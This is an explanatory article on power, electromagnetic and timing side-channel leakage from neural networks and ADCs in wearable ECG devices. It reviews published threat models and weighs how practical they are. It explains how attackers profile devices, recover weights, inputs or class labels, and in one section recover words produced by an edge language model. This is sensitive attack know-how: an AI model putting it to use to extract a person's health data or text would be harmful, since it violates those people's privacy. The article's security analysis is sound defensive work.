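# Power and electromagnetic leakage from AI in wearables: physical threat models and the privacy of on-device sensor data

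## What happens inside a wearable when it classifies a heartbeat?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage between points on the skin. Doctors use it to find arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms. The most common is atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly and the risk of stroke rises. Smartwatches, fitness bands and chest patches now take ECGs too, and many contain software to classify the rhythm. A device that runs a trained model itself, instead of sending data to a server, is an edge device. Inference means running the model on new data to get a result, such as a heartbeat label.

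Processing heart data on the wrist is good for privacy, but the chip's power draw and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the numbers it computes on. Security researchers have long used such variations to recover secret keys from encryption hardware. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) surveys work from 2018 on that applies the same techniques to neural networks. A wearable that never transmits a reading could therefore still reveal something about it to a person who can measure the chip's power draw or electromagnetic field. How much it could reveal depends partly on what data the chip holds at each step.

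### From the skin to a clean waveform

The Apple Watch has one electrode in the crown, the small dial on the side, and another in a thin coating on the back crystal. The wearer rests a finger of the opposite hand on the crown for 30 seconds, which closes a circuit from one arm to the other (Apple, 2020). At this point the personal data is a fluctuating voltage of about a thousandth of a volt. An amplifier enlarges the voltage difference between the two electrodes and suppresses the voltage they share, such as hum from nearby wiring.

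The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then measures the amplified voltage at regular intervals and records each measurement as a number. In *X-HEEP*, Machetti, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) built a test chip for health monitoring and used it to run a heartbeat classifier that takes three ECG channels, each sampled 256 times a second at 16 bits a sample. Fifteen seconds of these samples take up 22.5 kibibytes, about the size of a short text document. The samples are the most complete record the device will ever hold, and anyone who had them could redraw the ECG and show it to a cardiologist.

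Breathing and movement make the raw signal drift, and muscles add noise. Most of the published detail on how small devices handle this comes from research prototypes, one of which serves as the example here. *A Tiny Transformer for Low-Power Arrhythmia Classification on Microcontrollers* (Busia, Scrugli and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete pipeline for a microcontroller, a small low-power chip that combines processor, memory and interfaces. The program estimates the slow drift and subtracts it, filters out fast electrical noise, and then looks for the R peak, the tall spike in each heartbeat. It cuts out a window of 198 samples around each peak, a little over half a second, and records the time since the previous peak and the time until the next one.

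Those two intervals are themselves personal data. They give the heart rate, and their irregularity over many beats is the main sign of atrial fibrillation, so the program has medical information before the neural network starts.

This chip would also spend most of its time on the preparation. Busia and colleagues report 0.77 milliseconds of filtering and peak detection for every new sample, and their recordings have 360 samples a second, so preparation takes about 277 milliseconds of each second. The neural network needs 4.28 milliseconds a beat, or roughly 5 milliseconds a second at a resting heart rate of 70. Research on leakage from AI in wearables mostly concerns the network, but the processor also handles the wearer's waveform during the preparation.

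### What the neural network does with it

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple operation, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. With three inputs:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)$$

A single neuron can act as a crude detector of spikes in an ECG. Suppose its inputs are three neighbouring samples around a sharp peak, scaled to 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, its weights are −0.5, 1.2 and −0.4, and its bias is −0.3. Multiplying each input by its weight gives −0.10, 1.20 and 0.12, which add up to 1.22, and adding the bias gives 0.92. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.92. For a flat stretch of the ECG, with samples of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the products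 are −0.05, 0.24 and −0.04. Their sum plus the bias is −0.15, so the output is 0.

The network's weights stay the same from one heartbeat to the next. Training sets them before the device ships by adjusting them repeatedly until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. During inference, only the inputs change, and the products, sums and outputs change with them. All of these intermediate numbers are therefore derived from the wearer's heartbeat, even though none of them looks like an ECG.

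A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same inputs, and a network is a series of layers in which each takes the previous one's outputs. The first layer in the model by Busia and colleagues is close to the worked example. It has 16 units with three inputs each and processes the window three samples at a time, which turns 198 samples into 66 groups of 16 numbers. These units compute only the weighted sum and bias; the activation functions come later. The next stage compares each of the 66 groups with all the others, so a feature early in the beat can influence how the network processes a later one. This stage makes the model a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The last layer combines the result with the two intervals between peaks and produces five scores, one for each kind of heartbeat. The highest score determines the label.

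The model has 6,649 parameters (weights and biases), whereas large language models have billions. It occupies 49 kilobytes of memory. The parameters take up less than 7 kilobytes at one byte each, and most of the rest holds partial results. The comparisons take up about 35 kilobytes, because the model makes them eight times in parallel and fills a 66-by-66 table each time. So most of the classifier's memory holds numbers computed from the wearer's heartbeat.

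One inference on GAP9, a commercial low-power chip, uses 0.09 millijoules. The model's accuracy is 98.97% on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of ECGs from 47 people. About 89% of the beats are normal, so a program that labelled every beat normal would score about 89%. The model correctly identified 98% of the abnormal beats that start in the lower chambers, 85% of those that start above them, and 77% of fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal beat merge. It identified hardly any of the fifth class, unclassifiable beats, of which the collection has only 15.

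Busia and colleagues also split beats at random between training and testing, so the same patients appeared in both sets. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) criticise this common practice in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* because it inflates accuracy, and note that scores tend to fall when researchers keep the patients separate. A new wearer's heartbeats are not in the training data, so the model may be less accurate for them than the test results suggest. This also matters for privacy, because someone who managed to learn the label from outside the device would learn the model's classification, which could be wrong.

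### Where consumer products run the classifier

Several well-known products classify heartbeats on the wrist. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2018 review, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, Apple's ECG app analyses a 30-second recording on the watch and labels it as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or inconclusive. The result then syncs to the iPhone. Samsung's watch also calculates the heart rate and classifies the rhythm, then sends the data to the paired phone, which can turn the ECG into a PDF for a doctor (FDA, 2024). In Samsung's validation study, the classifier recognised 435 of 453 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 682 of 691 with normal rhythm. WHOOP's ECG feature, which the FDA cleared in April 2025 (FDA, 2025), has a classification library in the strap's firmware and further modules on the phone and in the cloud, according to Innolitics'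 copy of the filing.

Background monitoring, which uses light to sense the pulse and needs no finger on an electrode, varies more in where classification happens. According to Apple's white paper, the watch itself classifies each series of pulse intervals. Fitbit's *There’s a New Way to Assess Your Heart Rhythm for AFib* tells users to open the phone app each day and sync the previous night's data "so that it can be analyzed". The FDA's 2022 summary of the Fitbit feature, also on Innolitics' site, says that the wristband stores pulse data until it goes to a server and that the phone app acts as a display. This suggests that the analysis happens on the server, though neither document says so outright. The summary lists the same storage arrangement for Apple's original feature, so a watch can classify locally and still upload the data.

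It is harder to find out what kind of model these products contain. Apple calls its algorithms proprietary. Innolitics' *Withings ECG App* lists a machine-learning rhythm classifier for the Withings ScanWatch but doesn't give its architecture. A published prototype like that of Busia and colleagues is therefore a poor basis for claims about any particular watch, though it gives a reasonable picture of what fits on a wearable.

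### Side channels and traces

A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as time, power or emissions, that carries information about the data. The two that matter most here are power and electromagnetic emissions. A power measurement records how much electricity a device draws from moment to moment. An electromagnetic emission is the weak field around any running chip, which researchers pick up with a near-field probe, a small antenna held close to the chip. Both depend on how the chip's transistors switch, which depends on the data. A recording of either one while the device computes is called a trace.

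The test chip that Machetti and colleagues built draws less than 0.4 milliwatts while it collects samples and around 8 milliwatts while it multiplies matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. They were studying battery life and reported averages for each phase, but a more than twentyfold increase would be easy to see in any power trace. Differences caused by the data itself, such as a sample of 0.2 instead of 0.3, are far smaller, and the main kinds of analysis differ in how they deal with these small differences.

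The most direct method is to look for coarse patterns by eye in one or a few power or electromagnetic traces, which Méndez Real and Salvador call simple analysis. These patterns can show when a computation starts and stops, or that one stage takes longer than another. The method works when the secret visibly changes the shape of the trace, but fails when the effect of the data is smaller than the noise.

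Differential analysis uses statistics to recover a secret from noisy measurements. The observer collects many traces, guesses one small piece of the secret, such as a single weight, and predicts how power or emissions would vary from run to run if the guess were right. The guess whose predictions best fit the recordings is probably correct, and the observer moves on to the next piece. In its standard form, the technique needs the secret to stay the same while other data change. A network's weights stay the same from run to run, but each heartbeat is slightly different, which is one reason why a method that can extract a model can't necessarily extract a wearer's ECG.

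In profiling, the observer prepares before recording the target. They record a similar device while it processes known data, and learn what its traces look like for each kind of input. The observer then compares a trace from the target with these stored profiles and picks the closest match. This can work with very few recordings of the target, so it suits data that appears only once. However, Méndez Real and Salvador describe the preparation as requiring an exact copy of the system, full knowledge of how it implements the network, and control over its inputs. Anyone can buy a copy of a mass-market watch, but knowledge of a proprietary classifier is harder to get.

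### What local processing protects against

Busia and colleagues give privacy as a reason to process ECGs near the sensor. Data that stays on the device cannot leak from a company's database, and nobody can intercept it on the way there. Most of the products above get less of this benefit because they classify on the wrist and then send the recording to a phone. Apple's app stores the waveform with the label, the heart rate and any symptoms the wearer has reported, which can include fainting and chest pain.

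Encrypting stored or transmitted data does little to protect against physical observation. To multiply a sample by a weight, an ordinary processor needs both in readable form, and its power draw and emissions vary during the multiplication. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in 2021 Méndez Real and Salvador judged them too slow for practical systems, and a watch has less computing power to spare than almost any other device that runs a neural network.

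Local processing also moves the computation from a server in a locked building to a device that goes to the gym and the repair shop, and that a stranger might handle, for example by borrowing a fitness tracker. Méndez Real and Salvador assume that attackers can easily reach such devices. That is reasonable for a sensor on a lamp post but less obviously so for a watch, which computes on a live ECG only while its owner is wearing it and, in Apple's case, holding a finger on the crown. Anyone measuring that computation must be close to the wearer at the time or have tampered with the device beforehand.

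## What does the fitness-tracker threat model assume?

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) explains its threat model with a fitness tracker that uses a neural network to classify ECGs. The attacker first studies the tracker separately, feeding it known inputs and recording how its timing, power draw and emissions respond. Later, while the tracker is collecting and classifying its owner's ECG in normal use, the attacker records the tracker again with either an electromagnetic probe or a low-power hardware trojan, a malicious change that someone hid in the chip before the owner received the device. The attacker then combines the two sets of recordings to work out the ECG.

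The tracker is only an illustration. Maji and colleagues experimented on three small processors, two on development boards (circuit boards for prototyping) and one a custom research chip. The input data were images of handwritten digits and photographs of things like dogs and ships. They measured only power, with equipment wired into the supply, and read the timing of each operation from the power traces. They did not test a tracker, ECG data, an electromagnetic probe or a trojan. They recovered input images exactly on one of the processors, which is good evidence about that processor, but how far the result applies to a wearable depends on how closely the wearable resembles the test setup.

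The illustration has since reached a wider audience than the experiments. *Toward a stronger defense of personal data*, an MIT News article on a protective chip from the same group, opens with another hypothetical patient, a man who has had a heart attack and whose smartwatch monitors his ECG. It warns that an attacker could steal the data.

Maji and colleagues call their attacker passive, much like an eavesdropper. In this field, the word means only that the attacker doesn't interfere with the computation. A passive attacker can still choose the network's inputs, because Méndez Real and Salvador count feeding a network arbitrary data as normal, authorised use. A trojan is harder to call passive. Once in place it may only record, but somebody had to alter the chip first, and Méndez Real and Salvador class trojan insertion as an active attack, outside the scope of their survey. The scenario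 therefore has two possible attackers, one who gets near the wearer and one who tampered with the chip before it was sold.

### Copying a model and reading an input

*Leaky Nets* covers both the theft of a model and input recovery, which means reconstructing the data given to the model. The two need different powers. When a neuron multiplies a weight $w$ by an input $x$, a measurement of that step has a part that depends on both numbers, plus noise from the equipment and the rest of the chip:

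$$\text{measurement} = L(w, x) + \text{noise}$$

Someone who wants to copy the model is trying to recover the weights $w$, which stay the same between runs. They can choose an input $x$ and run the network on it as often as they like. If the noise is random, averaging $N$ runs shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so 100 runs reduce it to a tenth. They can then change $x$ and see how the measurement changes.

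An attacker who wants the wearer's ECG is trying to recover $x$. They can't choose $x$, because it comes from the wearer's heart, and they can't average repeated measurements of the same $x$, because each heartbeat produces new data.

Papers on copying models assume an attacker with a lot of freedom. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which is about protecting Edge TPUs, Google's small chips for running neural networks, treats physical access and chosen inputs as standard assumptions. It also assumes the attacker knows the network's general design and lacks only the weights. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) starts with an attacker who knows neither the design nor the weights but can also choose the inputs. Both descriptions fit a competitor who has bought the device and can keep it on a bench for as long as they want, but not someone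 who wants to learn about a stranger's heart.

An observer who sees each input only once can partly overcome that limit, because a network multiplies the same input by several weights in turn, so a single run contains several measurements that involve the same $x$. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, Batina and colleagues used this to recover the inputs of a digit-recognition network on a microcontroller from a single trace, but the technique didn't work with fewer than about 40 neurons in the first layer. In the ECG classifier by Busia and colleagues, the first layer multiplies each sample by only 16 weights. The two networks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the ECG would be safe, but fewer weights do give an observer fewer measurements of each sample.

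Membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in a model's training data, puts different people at risk. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) assumes an attacker who already has the record and knows its correct label. The attacker submits the record to the device and measures the power draw during inference. They also know the network's architecture, own a second device with the same hardware, and have other data of the same kind as the training set. If the target were the model in a watch, the victim would be someone whose ECG helped to train it, such as a volunteer in a clinical study. The attacker wouldn't have to go near any wearer if their own watch ran the same model and let them submit a record.

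### Getting near a device that someone is wearing

The threat model assumes that the attacker can measure the device while it computes. This is the assumption that fits a worn device least well. Maji and colleagues used boards whose power supply connections were easy to reach. To measure a finished watch's supply directly, someone would have to open the case or have put a trojan inside. An electromagnetic probe avoids that, and MIT News notes that an attacker who uses electromagnetic emissions doesn't need to possess the device. The attacker must still be close to the wearer.

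Other devices are easier targets than a watch, which can take an ECG only while someone is wearing it. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which a phone labels its owner's photographs while a hidden antenna nearby picks up the emissions. The phone can label photographs while locked and unattended on a table.

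The attacker may also have little time to take measurements. Apple's 30-second recording contains 35 heartbeats at a heart rate of 70. A classifier that worked beat by beat would run 35 times, each time on different data, while one that analysed the whole recording together might run only once. A device that classified every heartbeat would be far more exposed, with about 100,000 beats a day at the same heart rate. But someone with a probe would have to stay beside the wearer to record them, so continuous monitoring mostly helps an attacker who has a trojan in the device.

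Preparation takes much longer, but an attacker could do it at home without the victim. Liu and colleagues needed between 2 and 30 hours to record the profiling data for each combination of network and dataset.

### A matching device and a known model

An attacker can easily buy the same watch model for profiling, but it is hard to know how closely the two devices must match. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) built four versions of the same image classifier on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. The versions differed only in which circuits handled storage and arithmetic. A program trained on one version's emissions could identify an image's class from that version's emissions much more often than chance, but its accuracy on the other three fell to about 10% to 15%, when guessing would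 give 10%.

A software update on a watch changes less than that, since the circuits stay the same. Still, an update could rearrange the computation, and a profile built on the earlier software might no longer match the victim's watch. Differences between two units of the same product could matter as well. The 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They removed and remounted the measuring equipment, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 80.0%. That result is encouraging for an attacker, but remounting the equipment is a smaller change than moving to another person's device.

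Sources disagree about how much the attacker in *Leaky Nets* must know about the model. Méndez Real and Salvador list its input recovery among the methods that require both the architecture and the weights. Maji and colleagues present it as an advantage that the attacker can extract the weights rather than having to know them beforehand. But extraction requires chosen inputs, and Liu and colleagues object that an attacker who controls the input has no need to recover it.

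I think the objection is too strong for a mass-produced tracker, because the attacker controls the inputs of one unit and wants to read those of another, and both units probably contain the same weights.

The objection is stronger when the model is personal. Maji and colleagues mention medical models tailored to a single patient, and an attacker couldn't buy a second copy of such a model.

Maji and colleagues could set each number entering the network exactly. An attacker would struggle to do this even with their own copy of the watch, because a finished watch amplifies, digitises and filters the voltage it takes from the skin. An attacker at the electrodes could therefore influence the network's inputs only indirectly.

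### Finding the computation among everything else

Maji and colleagues used trigger signals to mark the beginning and end of the computation, so that each recording started at the right moment. Manufacturers have no reason to build such signals into a consumer tracker. The jump in power draw when the network starts would help an attacker somewhat, but *Leaky Nets* depends on timing individual operations within the network, which is much harder than detecting that the network has started.

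The researchers also kept the chip's peripherals, such as its data converters and communication interfaces, inactive while the network ran. They argue that this is realistic because a real device would acquire its data before running the network. That is plausible for a watch that records for 30 seconds and then analyses the recording, but less so for continuous monitoring. In the design by Busia and colleagues, for example, one or two new samples would arrive during each inference. A smartwatch may also be running its screen, radio and other sensors at the time.

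Some evidence suggests that an attacker can cope with a busier device. Liu and colleagues recorded a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, while it ran an ordinary operating system with the usual background activity, and could still tell what class of image it was processing. However, they used a trigger signal on the Pi, ran only one inference at a time, and slowed the processor to suit their recording equipment. They expect attacks on a device running several inferences at once to take considerably more effort.

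### Is one fact about the wearer enough?

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work on input recovery assumed too much to be a practical threat. Most of the attacks relied on details of the program or the circuit design. Several used a threshold specific to one implementation to separate light pixels from dark ones, or zeros from other values. Some required the model's weights, and recovering an image pixel by pixel could require recordings aligned to individual clock cycles. Liu and colleagues cite *Leaky Nets*, by Maji and colleagues, for several of these faults, but not always fairly. In places they group it with differential analysis, although it recovered inputs with timing and simple analysis.

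Liu and colleagues attempt only attribute recovery, which means learning one property of the input or output, such as its class, without reconstructing the data. An attacker needs the exact key to break encryption, but can violate a patient's privacy by learning just that the patient has a certain disease. Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan (2024) had already taken a similar approach in *SparseLeakyNets*, using timing to predict a network's classification.

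The attacker in this version doesn't know the network's weights or implementation details and never touches the target. They need a sufficiently similar device for profiling and must get near the target at least once. To learn the label the network produced rather than the input's true class, they must also see the network's outputs while profiling.

This argument applies naturally to ECGs, since the classifier exists to reduce a waveform to a label such as atrial fibrillation. The experiments are harder to apply because they used ten image classes in roughly equal numbers, so a guess would be right about one time in ten. In the heartbeat collection that Busia and colleagues used, an attacker who always guessed "normal" would usually be right without measuring anything. To learn something about a wearer's health, the attacker would have to pick out the rarer abnormal beats.

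To recover attributes, the attacker also depends more on a good match between the profiled implementation and the target. Liu and colleagues describe their method as "implementation-agnostic", and it worked on quite different devices, but only after fresh profiling on each. The later FPGA results suggest that a profile from one implementation may be useless on another, even when both run the same network.

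### The same assumptions with a language model

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar threat model to a different kind of private data, the text a language model writes. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on a Raspberry Pi 5. Their attacker uses a near-field probe beside the device to record its emissions while the model writes a reply. The attacker has no access to the software, memory or network traffic, makes no changes to the hardware, and prepares on a reference device. In the simplest of three attacks, the researchers identified which of 50 mostly medical words the model was producing with 97.2% accuracy.

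| Study | What the attacker wants | What they know about the model | Do they choose the target's inputs? | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maji and colleagues, model recovery | Weights and biases | Its layout | Yes | Power; image networks on small processors |
| Maji and colleagues, input recovery | The full input | Weights, known or extracted first | No | Power; images on small processors |
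| Sanjaya and Mishra | Whether a record was in the training data | Its architecture | Yes | Power; image networks on two microcontrollers |
| Liu and colleagues | The class of the input or output | Not the weights | No | Emissions; image networks on an FPGA and a Raspberry Pi |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Words in the reply, and the user's prompt | Everything, as the weights are public | No | Emissions; a language model on a Raspberry Pi |

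Alhalawani and colleagues' experiments are in some respects closer to the tracker scenario than those in *Leaky Nets*. Alhalawani and colleagues used a probe, and they identified each word from a single recording, as an attacker would have to do with a heartbeat.

The two cases differ most in what an observer knows about the model. Anyone can download Llama's weights and calculate the intermediate numbers for any prompt, and the more ambitious attacks in the study rely on this. The classifier in a commercial watch is usually secret. The language model also gives an observer more to record, because the step that the researchers targeted takes about 22.5 milliseconds for each word, roughly five times as long as a complete inference in the ECG classifier by Busia and colleagues. Alhalawani and colleagues reasonably point out that edge devices often sit in public places, but that describes a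 terminal in a waiting room better than a watch on someone's wrist.

The experiment also had help that the attacker in the threat model would lack. A trigger signal marked the relevant part of the computation, the processor ran at a fixed frequency, and the prompts always put the word of interest second in the reply. Alhalawani and colleagues state that a real attacker would not have the trigger. They suggest that software could find the right moment by recognising patterns in the trace, and that profiling over several sessions could deal with changing conditions. These are proposals, and the reported accuracy comes from recordings made with the laboratory aids. The researchers also split a single collection of 120,750 traces into training and test sets, so the result doesn't show how well a profile from the attacker's computer would work on the victim's.

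## Why do sensor values show up in timing, power and emissions?

These attacks all depend on a chip behaving slightly differently when it processes different numbers. Part of the difference is electrical, because the current needed to store or move a number depends on its binary digits. The rest comes from the program, which on some chips takes more steps to process some values than others.

### Switching, current and magnetic fields

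A digital chip represents a bit as a voltage on a wire, low for 0 and high for 1. Transistors switch the wire between the power supply and ground. The wire and everything attached to it store charge, like a tiny capacitor. The chip charges them from the supply to change a 0 to a 1, and drains the charge to ground to change it back. A wire whose value stays the same draws almost no current.

The standard formula for the average power that switching consumes is:

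$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

Here $C$ is the circuit's total capacitance, $V$ is the supply voltage, $f$ is the number of clock cycles per second, and $\alpha$ is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average cycle. A circuit with 100 picofarads of capacitance, running at 1 volt and 50 million cycles a second, uses 0.5 milliwatts if it charges 10% of the capacitance in each cycle and 0.55 milliwatts if it charges 11%. The design fixes the capacitance, and the voltage and clock speed usually stay the same during a calculation, but $\alpha$ depends on which bits change, and therefore on the data. The formula gives an average over many cycles, but an observer with fast enough equipment can follow the current almost from one cycle to the next.

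Electric current creates a magnetic field around a wire, and the field changes when the current does. A changing field produces a voltage in any nearby loop of wire. A near-field probe is essentially such a loop, so it responds to the bursts of current that occur when transistors switch, but not to steady current. The field fades quickly with distance because the current flowing into a circuit returns along a nearby path, and the fields from the two paths nearly cancel further away. At distances much larger than the current loop, doubling the distance reduces the field to about an eighth.

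### Counting the ones

The Hamming weight of a number is how many ones it contains in binary. In four bits, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so 7 has a weight of 3 and 8 has a weight of 1. Suppose a register, a small storage location in the processor, contains 0000. Storing 7 there flips three bits and storing 8 flips one, so the smaller number draws more current. The number of bits that change is the Hamming distance. If the register contains 7 and the chip replaces it with 8, all four bits flip, so the Hamming distance is 4.

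In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues predict how much power a neural-network circuit draws. They use the Hamming weight for the first result, because the register starts at zero, and the Hamming distance for later ones. In their model, total power is the sum of a part that depends on the numbers being processed, a part that depends on the operation, such as a multiplication, a constant amount, and random noise. The wearer's readings directly affect the first part, which an observer has to separate from the rest.

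Even an exact count of the ones in a number usually wouldn't identify it. Of the 256 values that fit in eight bits, 70 have a Hamming weight of 4, and only 0 and 255 have a unique weight. If every value were equally likely, the count would provide an average of about 2.5 of the 8 bits of information.

Leakage from further calculations on the same number can narrow down its value. In binary, 7, 11 and 13 all contain three ones, so they have the same Hamming weight. If the network multiplies each by a network weight of 3, the results are 21, 33 and 39, which contain three, two and four ones. How much an attacker can learn about a sample therefore depends partly on how many weights the first layer applies to it.

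Negative numbers make the effect larger. Most processors store −3 in eight bits as 11111101, which has seven ones, and 3 as 00000011, which has two. An ECG hovers around zero once a program has removed the drift, so a tiny voltage drop from just above zero to just below can flip most of the bits in a register. This follows from how processors store numbers, and it doesn't show that anyone could detect the change on a particular watch.

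Maji and colleagues measured a similar effect in a version of the ReLU function that they wrote to take the same time for every input. Its power draw still depended on the data. One of its intermediate results is eight ones if the neuron's sum is positive and eight zeros if it is negative. With a little over 25 measurements, they could statistically distinguish the power traces for positive and negative sums.

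### When a calculation takes longer for some numbers

A program's running time depends on its data if it repeats a step until a number meets some condition, or skips a step for certain values. Small processors are prone to these timing differences because they lack circuits for some kinds of arithmetic and run short programs instead. The three processors in *Leaky Nets* all lack hardware for floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions and very large or small values. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a mantissa (at least 1 and less than 2) and an exponent. The mantissa is multiplied by 2 raised to the exponent, so 5 is 1.25 × 2² and 200 is 1.5625 × 2⁷.

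A sensor reading usually starts as a whole number, so a program that calculates in floating point has to convert it. The appendix to *Leaky Nets* describes this conversion for an 8-bit reading on the ATmega328P, the processor on the Arduino Uno hobby board. The program sets the exponent to 7 and divides the reading by 128. If the result is less than 1, the program doubles it by shifting its bits one place to the left, lowers the exponent by 1 and checks again.

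For a reading of 200, the division gives 1.5625, which is already above 1, so the program doesn't shift anything. For a reading of 5, the division gives 0.0390625. The program shifts this five times, doubling it to 0.078125, 0.15625, 0.3125, 0.625 and finally 1.25, and the exponent ends at 2. Each shift takes time, so someone who knows only how long the conversion took can tell that the first reading was between 128 and 255 and the second was between 4 and 7.

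| Shifts | Possible readings | Number of possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128–255 | 128 |
| 1 | 64–127 | 64 |
| 2 | 32–63 | 32 |
| 3 | 16–31 | 16 |
| 4 | 8–15 | 8 |
| 5 | 4–7 | 4 |
| 6 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

The leak reveals much more about small readings than large ones. How much it would reveal about an ECG depends on how the device scales the signal. If the flat parts were around 150 and the peaks around 230, every sample would take the same time to convert, and this step would reveal nothing about the heartbeat. If the flat parts were around 10, the peaks would stand out clearly.

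The leak also depends on the processor. On the ARM Cortex-M0+, a more modern design for small devices, Maji and colleagues found that the conversion time revealed negligible information. On their custom RISC-V chip, the conversion always took the same time. All three processors handle floating-point numbers in software, so the lack of floating-point hardware can't by itself explain the leak on the ATmega328P. A classifier that works in whole numbers has little need for this conversion. Busia and colleagues' classifier, for example, stores each parameter in one byte.

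Floating-point multiplication leaks different information. On the ATmega328P it takes about 148 clock cycles on average, but the exact number varies with the two numbers' mantissas, not their exponents. The readings 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 all have a mantissa of 1.25, so multiplying any of them by the same weight takes the same time, although their conversion times differ. Multiplication times also varied on the other two processors, but they varied less on the Cortex-M0+, so an observer there would need to see the same reading multiplied by many more weights.

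ReLU's timing reveals only whether a sum is positive or negative. In floating point on the ATmega328P, it finishes sooner for positive sums. In the earlier example, the spike-detecting neuron's sum was 0.92 for a sharp peak and −0.15 for a flat stretch, so ReLU's timing would indicate which of the two the neuron had received. Maji and colleagues found this kind of timing difference on all three processors, in both floating-point and whole-number arithmetic. Other common activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, leaked more than the sign.

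Division can reveal a reading in full. Some programs divide each 8-bit reading by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. Without a hardware divider, the processor does long division in binary. At each step, it subtracts the divisor and writes a 1 if the divisor fits, or writes a 0 if it doesn't. The subtraction takes extra time and adds a second peak to the power trace. Dividing by 255 repeats the reading's binary digits, so 128, which is 10000000 in binary, becomes 0.1000000010000000... The peaks therefore match the binary digits of the reading. On the Cortex-M0+, the total time rose with the number of ones in the result. The RISC-V chip's hardware divider always takes 32 cycles, so its timing revealed nothing about the reading.

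Some networks save energy by skipping any multiplication by zero. For a picture of a white digit on a black background, this separates the digit from the background, but Maji and colleagues note that the method doesn't work on general images. Zeros also appear inside the network because ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, so the number of multiplications in later layers, and hence the total running time, depends on the input. Maji and colleagues targeted this kind of network in *SparseLeakyNets*.

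Timing differences occur in ordinary software on larger processors too. Liu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, in which most classes of image had measurably different running times. The main cause was max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring numbers.

### Leakage before the network runs

The ADC processes every sample of the ECG before any software does, and it can leak as well. According to MIT News' *Stronger security for smart devices*, a common type of ADC repeatedly halves the range of possible values. If a four-bit converter covers the range from 0 to 16 and the input is 11.3, it first compares the input with 8 and records a 1 because the input is higher. It then compares the input with 12, 10 and 11, and records 0, 1 and 1. The result is 1011, or 11 in decimal.

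The converter compares each input with a series of thresholds. It sets each new threshold by switching capacitors, which draw different amounts of current depending on the earlier results, so the supply current leaks information about each decision. Jeong, Chandrakasan and Lee (2020) point out in *S2ADC* that the comparator and the control logic leak too. The number of steps reveals nothing, because every input goes through the same number of comparisons.

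Jeong and colleagues built a 12-bit converter of this type and measured its supply current while it digitised a steadily rising voltage. They used 500,000 of these measurements and the correct outputs to train one neural network for each bit. They then tested the networks on three other chips of the same design, using another rising voltage, sine waves at five frequencies, and a recorded ECG. Using only the supply current, the networks identified each bit of the rising voltage correctly more than 99% of the time, except for the least significant bit. On one chip, the reconstructed ECG matched the converter's true output almost perfectly over 50,000 samples.

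The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. In a 12-bit converter, a mistake in the last bit changes the reading by one step out of 4,096, which would be invisible in a plotted ECG, while a mistake in the first bit changes it by 2,048 steps. One of the three chips had a noticeably larger overall error because the networks were slightly less accurate on its first few bits.

The method also worked on two commercial 12-bit converters from different manufacturers, with accuracy above 99% for all but the last two bits. *Secure analog-to-digital conversion against power side-channel attack* (Jeong, 2020) reports that a second kind of neural network was also very accurate.

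These results remove several obstacles in the fitness-tracker scenario. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, because the leak comes from an earlier stage and would exist even in a wearable without AI. An off-the-shelf converter is easy to buy for profiling, and the tests on three other chips are direct evidence that a profile made on one unit can work on another. The attacker also gets the waveform itself, which contains far more information than a label.

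However, Jeong and colleagues measured at the converter's own supply pins and recorded the control logic separately from the other parts. In a finished watch, the converter may share a chip and a power supply with a processor, which would add its own fluctuations to the current. The leakage also depended heavily on where they measured, since the current on the ground side leaked very little.

Electromagnetic emissions can reveal the output too. Ashok (2021) examined this in *Hardware Security with Electromagnetic Side Channels*, and MIT News reports that an electromagnetic attack on an ADC was just as effective as one that measured power, even with the probe 1 centimetre from the chip. The article also describes a scenario, not an experiment, in which someone steals data from an implanted medical device this way. A centimetre is roughly the thickness of a watch, but the test measured the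 distance to a chip, and a watch has a case, a battery and other electronics around it.

Not every component leaks this readily. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) measured emissions from four common types of component, including amplifiers and ADCs. In at least one case, passive listening picked up nothing useful, and the secret signal appeared only when the researchers directed electromagnetic energy at the component. Doing that to someone's watch would be an active attack, unlike the eavesdropping in the tracker scenario.

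### What hides the signal

Whether an observer can use a leak depends on how large it is compared with everything else in the measurement. Engineers express this as the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{variation caused by the targeted data}}{\text{variation caused by everything else}}$$

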